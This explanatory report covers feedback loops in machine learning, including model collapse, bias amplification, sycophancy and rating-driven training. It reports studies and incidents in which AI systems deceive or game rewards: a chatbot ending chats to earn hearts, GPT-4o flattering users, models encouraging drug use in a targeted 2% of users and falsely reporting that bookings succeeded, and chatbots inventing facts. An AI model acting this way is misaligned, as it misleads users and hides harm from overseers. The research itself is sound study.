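| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate causes a default |

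Selective records usually arise through the ML model loop. The sampling loop has a similar effect earlier, when people leave or never apply. Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction allows for changes in both measurements and outcomes, so it can describe the individual, feature and outcome loops. Pagan and colleagues also describe adversarial versions, in which people respond strategically to the system. For example, a loan applicant might open extra lines of credit to improve a score without becoming more able to repay.

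The distinctions matter because one system can have several loops at once, and fixing one may leave the others running. A lending system can have all five. If a bank approved a random few of the applicants it would normally reject, it would learn how often such people repay. But it would learn nothing about people who had stopped applying, and if it charged those applicants a high interest rate, their defaults would still partly reflect that rate.

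In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of a recommender system, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and the group less interested in the recommended item shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. Reweighting the remaining users' clicks could give those 89 more influence on the model, but it would not bring back the people who had left.

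## When a model is trained on its own output

In a hospital or a police department, people act on a model's output, and the results of their actions become its training data. The loop is shorter when the output itself becomes training data for the same model or its successor. For example, a language model writes a web page, a developer collects that page along with millions of others, and the next version of the model is trained on them.

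Researchers call all model-generated data synthetic, but *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes data that developers use deliberately from data that enters training sets inadvertently because model outputs have polluted the source. Suppose a developer has a model write 1,000 short programs, runs them, and trains the next model on the 600 that work. The programs are synthetic, but testing them adds information that the model didn't supply, whereas model-generated web pages that a scraper picks up by accident get no such test.

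It also matters which model wrote the data. If an old model rewrites textbooks to train a new one, its mistakes pass to the new model once. This becomes a feedback loop only if the new model writes training data for its own successors. An agent that rereads its own notes creates a similar loop without any retraining.

### How rare cases disappear

The simplest example uses a Gaussian, a bell curve defined by only its mean and variance. We draw n samples from the original curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. We then discard the samples, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and repeat.

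The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this figure comes out too small, on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n. If σ² is the original variance, then after t generations

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t · σ²

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of what remains. About 37% is left after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

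The narrowing affects rare cases most. In the original curve, about one value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. A curve with the same centre and 37% of the variance puts only about one value in 1,000 that far out, so a sample of 100 will usually contain none. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 generations, so the model loses one side of the original data faster than the other.

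Let e(t) be the share of the original variance that the model has lost, on average. Then

e(t+1) = (1 − 1/n)·e(t) + 1/n

This is the equation for the shop's wrong answers, with a gain of 0.99 and a new error of 1 percentage point per round. Its value settles at b/(1 − g), which here is 100%. Although the gain is below 1, the model eventually loses everything, because each generation adds a new sampling error and nearly all of the old error carries over.

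Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still falls to zero. Each generation now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves only 96% of the original. The average over many runs stays constant only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them. For the same reason, the 37% figure is too high for a typical run. With maximum likelihood and n = 100, such a run has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 generations.

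More data slow the process down. Suresh and colleagues find that the standard deviation takes roughly as many generations to collapse as there are training examples, which would be a very long time for a model trained on billions of them. But a large dataset doesn't protect every item in it. They also studied what happens to words when each generation draws a new corpus from the word frequencies of the last, and found that the time a word takes to disappear is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred at the start. By their formula, a word that occurred once in a large corpus has a 63% chance of surviving one generation and a 16% chance of surviving ten. A word that occurred ten times has an 82% chance of surviving ten generations, and one that occurred 100 times is almost certain to. These chances depend on the word's own count, so a word that occurs once is as likely to disappear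 from a corpus of a million words as from one of a trillion.

### The argument for model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of loss widely known. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by one model pollute the training set of the next. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. The paper attributes collapse to the sampling error seen in the Gaussian example, to models too simple to represent the data, and to flaws in the training procedure.

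Researchers tested the effects of this kind of training on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a standard collection of text, then had it read each passage of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and write the next 64. These continuations became the training set for the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, but training on generated text raised it again. Given a passage about the building of church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

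The argument that future models will collapse needs three premises:

1. Generated data replace human data in training sets.
2. Nobody filters the generated data.
3. Nothing from outside the loop corrects the errors.

If all three hold, each generation inherits its predecessors' errors and adds its own. Shumailov and colleagues prove that collapse follows in simple cases, including a Gaussian with the corrected variance. For real systems, they warn only against "indiscriminate" use of generated data, and they recommend that developers preserve the original data and keep collecting human-written text. The disagreement is mostly about whether developers will do something like this anyway.

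### Replacing data or keeping it

Developers usually keep their old data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares training each model only on its predecessor's output (replacement) with adding that output to the original data and all earlier outputs (accumulation).

Researchers trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on a collection of simple children's stories, then trained each new generation using text generated by earlier models. When the generated text replaced the previous training data, error on test data rose with each generation. When it was added to the existing data instead, the error stayed the same or fell. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained only on generated text still got worse when given equally large datasets, though more slowly.

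The mathematics shows why. Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, where each generation's data contain some random noise. Let E be the test error of the first model. After t generations,

- with replacement, the error is E · t
- with accumulation, the error is E · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²), which never exceeds E · π²/6, or about 1.64 E

When data accumulates across generations, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data at that point. Because the error is squared, that batch's noise is weighted by 1/i². After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original if each new batch replaces the old data, but only 1.64 times if the data accumulates.

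A similar result holds for the Gaussian. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) shows that if developers keep all earlier data, the expected variance stays above (1 − 2/n) times its original value even if they never add another real sample. For n = 100, that bound is 98% of the original variance, compared with 37% after 100 generations in which new data replaces the old.

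Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated data can do worse than one trained on the real data alone, because so much of the accumulated data is synthetic. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with generated faces, the error kept rising under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate minor ones such as glasses, the kind of rare detail that early collapse removes.

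Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare cases. In one experiment with generated images, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. In this report's terms, that error is entrenched. The language model experiment looks similar. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, in an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper, perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

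Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate that, given the amount of text in the world, total collapse would take trillions of generations of models even with replacement, which is a good reason not to expect models to end up repeating a single sentence. But rare material can vanish within a few generations whatever the size of the corpus, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it to be lost.

### Filtering the output

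A filter can cut the loop's gain sharply, but only if its mistakes differ from the model's. Suppose 10 of every 100 generated answers are wrong, and the filter rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Two wrong answers and about 86 right ones remain, so 2.3% of the training set is wrong. If the next model has the same error rate, the gain is 0.23. If the filter is instead another copy of the model, which accepts all ten wrong answers and still rejects 5% of the right ones, the share of wrong answers rises to 10.5% and the gain is 1.05.

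Programs and mathematics suit this approach because a developer can run the program or compare the answer with a known one. But many developers don't check most of their synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source language models, describes training on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. For most of these, the developers didn't check the mathematical answers or run the code, and removed only gross defects, such as text that breaks off or repeats endlessly. They argue that a long solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict filtering would reduce the variety of the data, which they consider the main constraint at this scale. They treat the wrong tokens as ordinary noise. This is reasonable if the mistakes are scattered, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, but a mistake that the generator makes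 every time won't.

A developer using text from the web might prefer to remove all generated material, good or bad. Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection as an open problem, but their simulations suggest that it would help a great deal. With a million samples, 90% to 95% of them generated, the full pool gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a thousandth of its real samples, so discarding the generated samples would have given a far better estimate.

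### Fresh data from outside the loop

A closed loop can't recover information that it has lost, but people continue to produce new writing, photographs and measurements that can be added to the training data. Turgeman and Tirer worked out how much of this real data a model needs, assuming that nobody can tell it apart from the generated data. For each round of training, they multiply the fraction of the new batch that is real by the batch's share of the whole pool. If the sum of these products grows without limit, the fitted curve approaches the true one, but otherwise some error remains permanently.

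With batches of equal size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If 1% of every batch is real, the sum is 0.01 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so even 1% is enough. The real share can even shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly. If it falls as fast as 1/t, the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches about 1.64, and the model never fully recovers.

"Enough" can mean an impossibly long time. When less than half of each new batch is generated, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data. When 90% is generated, halving the squared error of the mean takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much, so the error is entrenched in practice, even though in theory it eventually disappears. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image model repeatedly on small photographs. When every batch included some real images, the model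 became better than it was at the start, though the improvement eventually stopped if most of the images were generated. With no real images, it never improved, but it didn't get worse without limit either.

*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a less optimistic result, known as strong model collapse, in which even a small proportion of synthetic data leaves an error that no amount of additional data will remove. The two results rest on different assumptions. Turgeman and Tirer's synthetic data come from the current model, so they improve as the model improves. If the synthetic data come instead from a source that is wrong in a fixed way, collecting more of the same mixture only reproduces the error more precisely.

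The outside correction can also be indirect. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In one example, a model trains only on another model's output and doesn't collapse, because the other model gets its information from stable sources. A model risks collapse when its data can be traced back to a model with no such source.

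### How models trained on synthetic data have fared

Frontier models have not collapsed. Turgeman and Tirer (November 2026) note that generative models continue to improve dramatically, although developers commonly train them on web data that may include earlier models' output. Many developers also add synthetic data on purpose. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for one open model, about 6.5 trillion of them from rephrased web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of rephrasing web pages and describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens built with the best one.

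This is strong evidence against the prediction that large amounts of generated text in a training set will ruin a model. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop. A rephrased web page still takes its content from the original, so every document adds fresh human information. Companies have also increased computing power and improved their filters over the same period, which could hide a modest loss. The usual benchmarks measure average performance on common tasks, so a model could score higher each year while losing knowledge of rare dialects or obscure facts.

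### Bias, toxicity and repetition

Training on model outputs can worsen a particular bias as well as reduce variety. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines when this happens. In each round of its set-up, people label m new examples and the current model labels another k. The researchers add all of these to the training set and train a new model on everything so far. This resembles a photo site where some users write their own tags and others accept the software's suggestions.

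The outcome depends heavily on how the model handles uncertainty. Suppose two-thirds of the photographs in a dataset show nurses, one-third show doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most likely label will call everyone a nurse. If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and it rises again in the next round. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions will get more individual pictures wrong, but it will call two-thirds of the people nurses, so the share stays at 67%.

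Taori and Hashimoto call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias of the resulting model is always within some small distance δ of the bias in its training data. They prove that the loop can then never push the model's bias further than

δ · (m + k)/m

from the bias in the human data. This is b/(1 − g) again, with δ as the fresh error and the share of new data that the model labels, k/(m + k), as the gain. If that share is 80%, the limit is five times δ, and if it is 50%, twice δ.

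Their first test was fairly reassuring. They trained image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds of the loop, with 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its overall accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because it had more data. These classifiers always gave their most likely label, as did the model that called everyone a nurse. But networks that fit their training examples almost perfectly tend to reproduce the mixture of labels in them, including the minority ones, so they behave like random samplers.

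Gender labels were much less stable. The second test used photographs of people doing things such as cooking, and focused on activities where the dataset already showed mostly women. In the human labels for these activities, 70% of the people were female. The first model labelled 90% as female. After 16 rounds, the figure rose to 97% with 80% model-labelled data and 95% with 50%. Labels for mostly male activities became more male. The first model was already bad, accounting for 20 of the 27 points of distortion, and feedback made it somewhat worse. The theory had correctly indicated this risk, because with δ at 20 points the limit is above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

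In the third test, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences from the web, many of them toxic. Taori and Hashimoto generated the completions with two methods. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, here those that together account for 90% of the probability.

| Measure | Human text | Nucleus sampling, first and last model | Beam search, first and last model |
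|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 23% | 14.5%, 14.5% | 14.5%, 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetition | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2.5, 5.7 |

With beam search, toxicity fell. This was the same kind of error, even though most people would welcome it, because the model started out less toxic than the human text and moved further from it. Repetition more than doubled, exceeding the theoretical limit, which was possible because beam search doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Both measures were much more stable with nucleus sampling.

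As a remedy, Taori and Hashimoto trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its training data and behaved more like a sampler. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the text became less coherent and the memorised share of it rose from 11% to 25%. For most purposes, switching to sampling would fix the problem with less compute.

These results suggest that some of the deterioration Shumailov and colleagues reported as model collapse may have come from generating the training text with beam search, and not from the loop alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used sampling and still found that replacement made models worse, but the error rose faster at a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely words.

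Taori and Hashimoto assume that every model output goes into the next dataset, but in real use people choose which outputs to post, and developers choose which to train on. Selection can make a rare feature more common instead of less. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain some odd word, and an answer with the word is twice as likely to be selected for training. If each new model reproduces its training data faithfully, the share rises from 1% to 2%, then 3.9%, then 7.5%, and passes 90% in the tenth round. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because the bias comes from the selection.

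### OpenAI's goblins

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Its *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

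With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a larger increase in mentions of goblins, and a second investigation found that the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy had instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it. If the model had been picking up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

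The instructions explained part of this, but staff suspected that training was making it worse. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The outputs came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which reward signals shape the model. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. It was meant to reward a playful style, and creature metaphors happened to score well, which nobody had intended.

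This didn't explain why goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose together, by almost the same proportion, although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality. A model uses the same parameters in every setting, so training that changes its style in one setting can change it in others.

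OpenAI then describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful outputs, some of which contain the tic, and the model produces more such outputs. Some of these become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, and this makes the tic still more likely. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also among the overused creatures, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

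The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Employees noticed this as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction there to suppress the mentions. That instruction reduces the mentions in use but does not change the model's parameters.

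The case clearly shows that rewarding one personality can favour an unintended habit, and that the habit can appear elsewhere. It is less clear how much reusing outputs contributed. The habit also grew during reinforcement learning without the Nerdy instructions, which suggests that it can transfer without any reuse. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data show that outputs did return as training examples, but GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward, since its training began before the diagnosis. OpenAI reports no controlled run that separates the effect of the reward from that of the reuse. To measure the loop's gain, the company could train two copies of a model with the same rewards, remove generated examples containing creature words from one copy's fine-tuning data, and compare how often each copy mentions goblins.

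## When people's ratings and judgements feed back into the model

OpenAI's goblins spread through a reward that the company had designed itself. Developers also build rewards and labels from the reactions of people who use a model or check its work. These people can catch errors that no automatic test would find, but the model can influence them too, and then their feedback returns some of its own errors to it. This happens in three loops:

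- In a ratings loop, users rate answers and developers turn the ratings into a reward signal. The next model gives more of the answers that users liked, and users rate those in turn.
- In a reviewer loop, people check a model's outputs before developers use them as labels. Working with the outputs shifts the reviewers' own judgement, so they pass some of the model's errors, which then train the next model.
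- In a belief loop, an answer changes what a user believes, and the user's next prompt carries the changed belief back to the model. This can happen within one conversation, without any retraining.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known ratings loop produced sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear even when doing so is inaccurate or unwise. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. After an update in April 2025, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

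OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

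The company's standard tests of the new version then gave generally good results, but none of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

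The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The A/B test also had a weakness that more users would not have fixed, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both in the new reward and as one of its measures for judging A/B tests. If users prefer agreeable answers, a sycophantic model earns more reward in training and then does better in the A/B test for the same reason. The test could therefore hide the error, while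 the expert testers' impressions came from outside this feedback loop.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal. It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had collected them for years. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The April update may have used the ratings in a new way or given them more weight.

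### One trip round the loop

It is unclear whether the GPT-4o feedback loop amplified the error, because only one pass through it is recorded. Ratings of earlier answers shaped the update, the update was more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o, so some of the error existed before the update. The update may have multiplied that error, which would be part of the gain g in the equation for the shop's wrong answers. Or it may have added a fixed amount through a badly weighted reward, which would be part of the fresh error b. To find out which, OpenAI would have had to train another model on ratings of the sycophantic one and see whether it was even more sycophantic. The case is still fair evidence that ratings can push a model in a harmful direction.

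Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with it. Let r be an answer's reward and β the strength of the training. In an idealised version of RLHF, each answer's probability changes in proportion to e^(βr). If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones, then

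odds of agreement after training = (m₁/m₀) · p/(1 − p)

So agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time and m₁/m₀ is 1.5. After training, it agrees 27% of the time. Shapira and colleagues analyse a single round, but if developers ran another round from each new model and the ratio stayed at 1.5, the share would rise to 36%, 46% and then 56%. While agreement is rare, the gain is close to 1.5 per round. If answers that correct the false belief had the same advantage instead, the share that agree would fall from 20% to 14% and then 10%.

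The weight of each answer grows exponentially with its reward, so strong training favours the highest-scoring answers most. A few agreeable answers with very high rewards can therefore make a model more sycophantic, even if answers that correct the user score better on average. A model that almost never agrees with the user's false belief changes little, because this kind of training can only favour answers the model already gives.

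The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, sycophancy rose when the researchers had a model write more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one.

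Thumbs ratings may be especially prone to rewarding sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer an answer that shares it. A separate rater is less likely to have the same misconception. They did not test the conjecture, but it fits chat products, where users rate answers to their own prompts.

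### Training a chatbot on hearts

A live experiment at Meta gives more direct evidence of how ratings change a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on this reward but the same weights for helpfulness and safety. Randomly assigned users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

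| Weight on the heart reward | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase in the share of replies with a heart was from 0.1% to 0.128%. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

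People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one in the records. The reward model treated the farewell as something users liked, and the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who had not finished. With the largest weight, it sometimes did so in reply after reply, usually when the prompt was unclear. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

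The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the increase from 0.72% to 2.8% measures the effect of one pass through the loop much better than the GPT-4o case does. Han and colleagues did not train another model on the hearts these versions received. A second pass might have produced even more goodbyes, or users might have tired of them and stopped giving hearts.

### Users who reward harmful answers

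Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because an experiment that might harm real people would be hard to justify. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which then rated the conversations. The researchers trained the model towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then used the new model in the next round.

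The researchers built about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, but the user could not see the failure. The other two involved advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The therapist encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The same happened with larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters.

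Realistically, not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who would to 2%. The model still learned to identify these users from cues in their background information and encourage their drug use, while behaving properly with the other 98%. This strategy earns the most reward because it satisfies both groups. It is also hard to find by sampling. Even if the model always behaved harmfully with the 2%, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

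Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models, and none when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, which masks the problem. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filter often missed.

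These experiments show that the training method can find and exploit a small group of users, but not how many real users would reward such answers or whether real conversations contain clear enough cues to identify them. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answers.

Later evidence from real ratings supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines thumbs ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in conversations that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering, meaning they might distort a user's beliefs, values or choices. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. People may have liked something else about these conversations,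 such as their warmth. Even so, a developer that trained on these ratings would reward answers from the flagged conversations.

### Reviewers who learn from the model

Reviewers' judgement can drift towards the model's, though they seem a safer source of labels than users because their job is to find errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

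The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups, increasing the bias from 3 percentage points to 15. Another 50 people then did the task with the network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also became more biased, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for the same faces. After some practice, they had almost no bias, but by the last part of the experiment they chose "more sad" 61% of the time.

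People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's switched in only 11% of disagreements, and their bias did not grow. Part of the difference came from whether people believed the answers were an AI's. When the researchers presented the human answers as coming from an AI, people switched 32% of the time, and when they presented the network's answers as human, people switched 17% of the time.

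The network's share of the amplification depended on the quality of its training labels. The participants' answers were right only 63% of the time. When labels are this noisy, a network can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer, as the model that labelled everyone a nurse did. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels, changing just enough of them to create a 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time.

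The experiment did not complete the feedback loop, because nobody trained another network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. Its participants were members of the public doing a quick, difficult visual task. A radiologist or a lawyer might resist a model's errors more, or might defer more under time pressure. The researchers do not know how long the bias lasts, and the experiment did not test whether experts lose their skill when a model does most of the work.

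### Wrong labels that someone has verified

Reviewers accept a larger share of a model's errors when they defer to it or lose their own skill. Suppose a model labels 100 support requests and gets 10 wrong. Reviewers accept 30% of those errors, correct the rest and leave the right labels alone. Three of the 100 "verified" labels are then wrong. If the model gets 30 wrong and reviewers accept the same share, nine of the verified labels are wrong.

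Now suppose developers train the next model on the verified labels. It reproduces their errors and makes new ones of its own on another 7% of requests. If a is the share of errors that reviewers accept, then

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 7

With a = 0.3, the error settles at 7/(1 − 0.3), which is 10%. If reviewers trust the model more or get worse at the task, a rises and so does the error. The table gives the values at which each case settles.

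| Errors that reviewers accept | Model's true error rate | Wrong labels in the verified set | Errors that reviewers catch, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| 60% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 7% |
| 80% | 35% | 28% | 7% |

The last column never changes because, once the error has settled, each round adds as many new errors as the reviewers remove, here 7%. A manager who measured the model's accuracy by how often reviewers corrected it would see a steady 93% while the true figure fell from 90% to 65%. To detect the drop, someone would have to label a sample of requests without the model's help.

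In this example the gain equals a, which cannot exceed 1, so careless review entrenches errors but cannot make them grow indefinitely. They can do so only if training also exaggerates them. Glickman and Sharot's network multiplied the bias in its labels by about five. If reviewers passed on 30% of such a model's bias, the gain would be 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the bias would grow until it reached a limit. With clean labels, the network's factor was 1, so the gain would be 0.3. Review and label quality therefore depend on each other, because reviewers who let more errors through also make the next set of labels noisier.

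Operators' diagnoses during an incident can feed back too, though they change a system's code and procedures more than its labels.

### Simulations of belief loops

In a belief loop, the model's answers influence the user's next question. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a loop with a perfectly rational user. She begins by giving each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, a 50% probability. In each round she voices an opinion, picking the false view with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then reports one fact, and she updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

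Each fact is weak evidence that points to the truth 60% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5. An impartial chatbot picks facts at random, but a sycophantic one picks or invents a fact that supports the opinion the user has just voiced. If she first voices the false view, one reply raises her confidence in it from 50% to 60%. She is now more likely to voice it again, and a second supporting reply takes her to 69%. She reaches 99%, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral, when replies supporting the false view outnumber those against it by 12.

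The study ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. When every reply was sycophantic, half the conversations ended in such a spiral, because the first opinion the user voiced largely decided the outcome. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial chatbot.

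To isolate the effect of feedback, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, so the user's belief could not affect the next reply. This chatbot still led some users to false beliefs, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did when both invented facts at the same rate.

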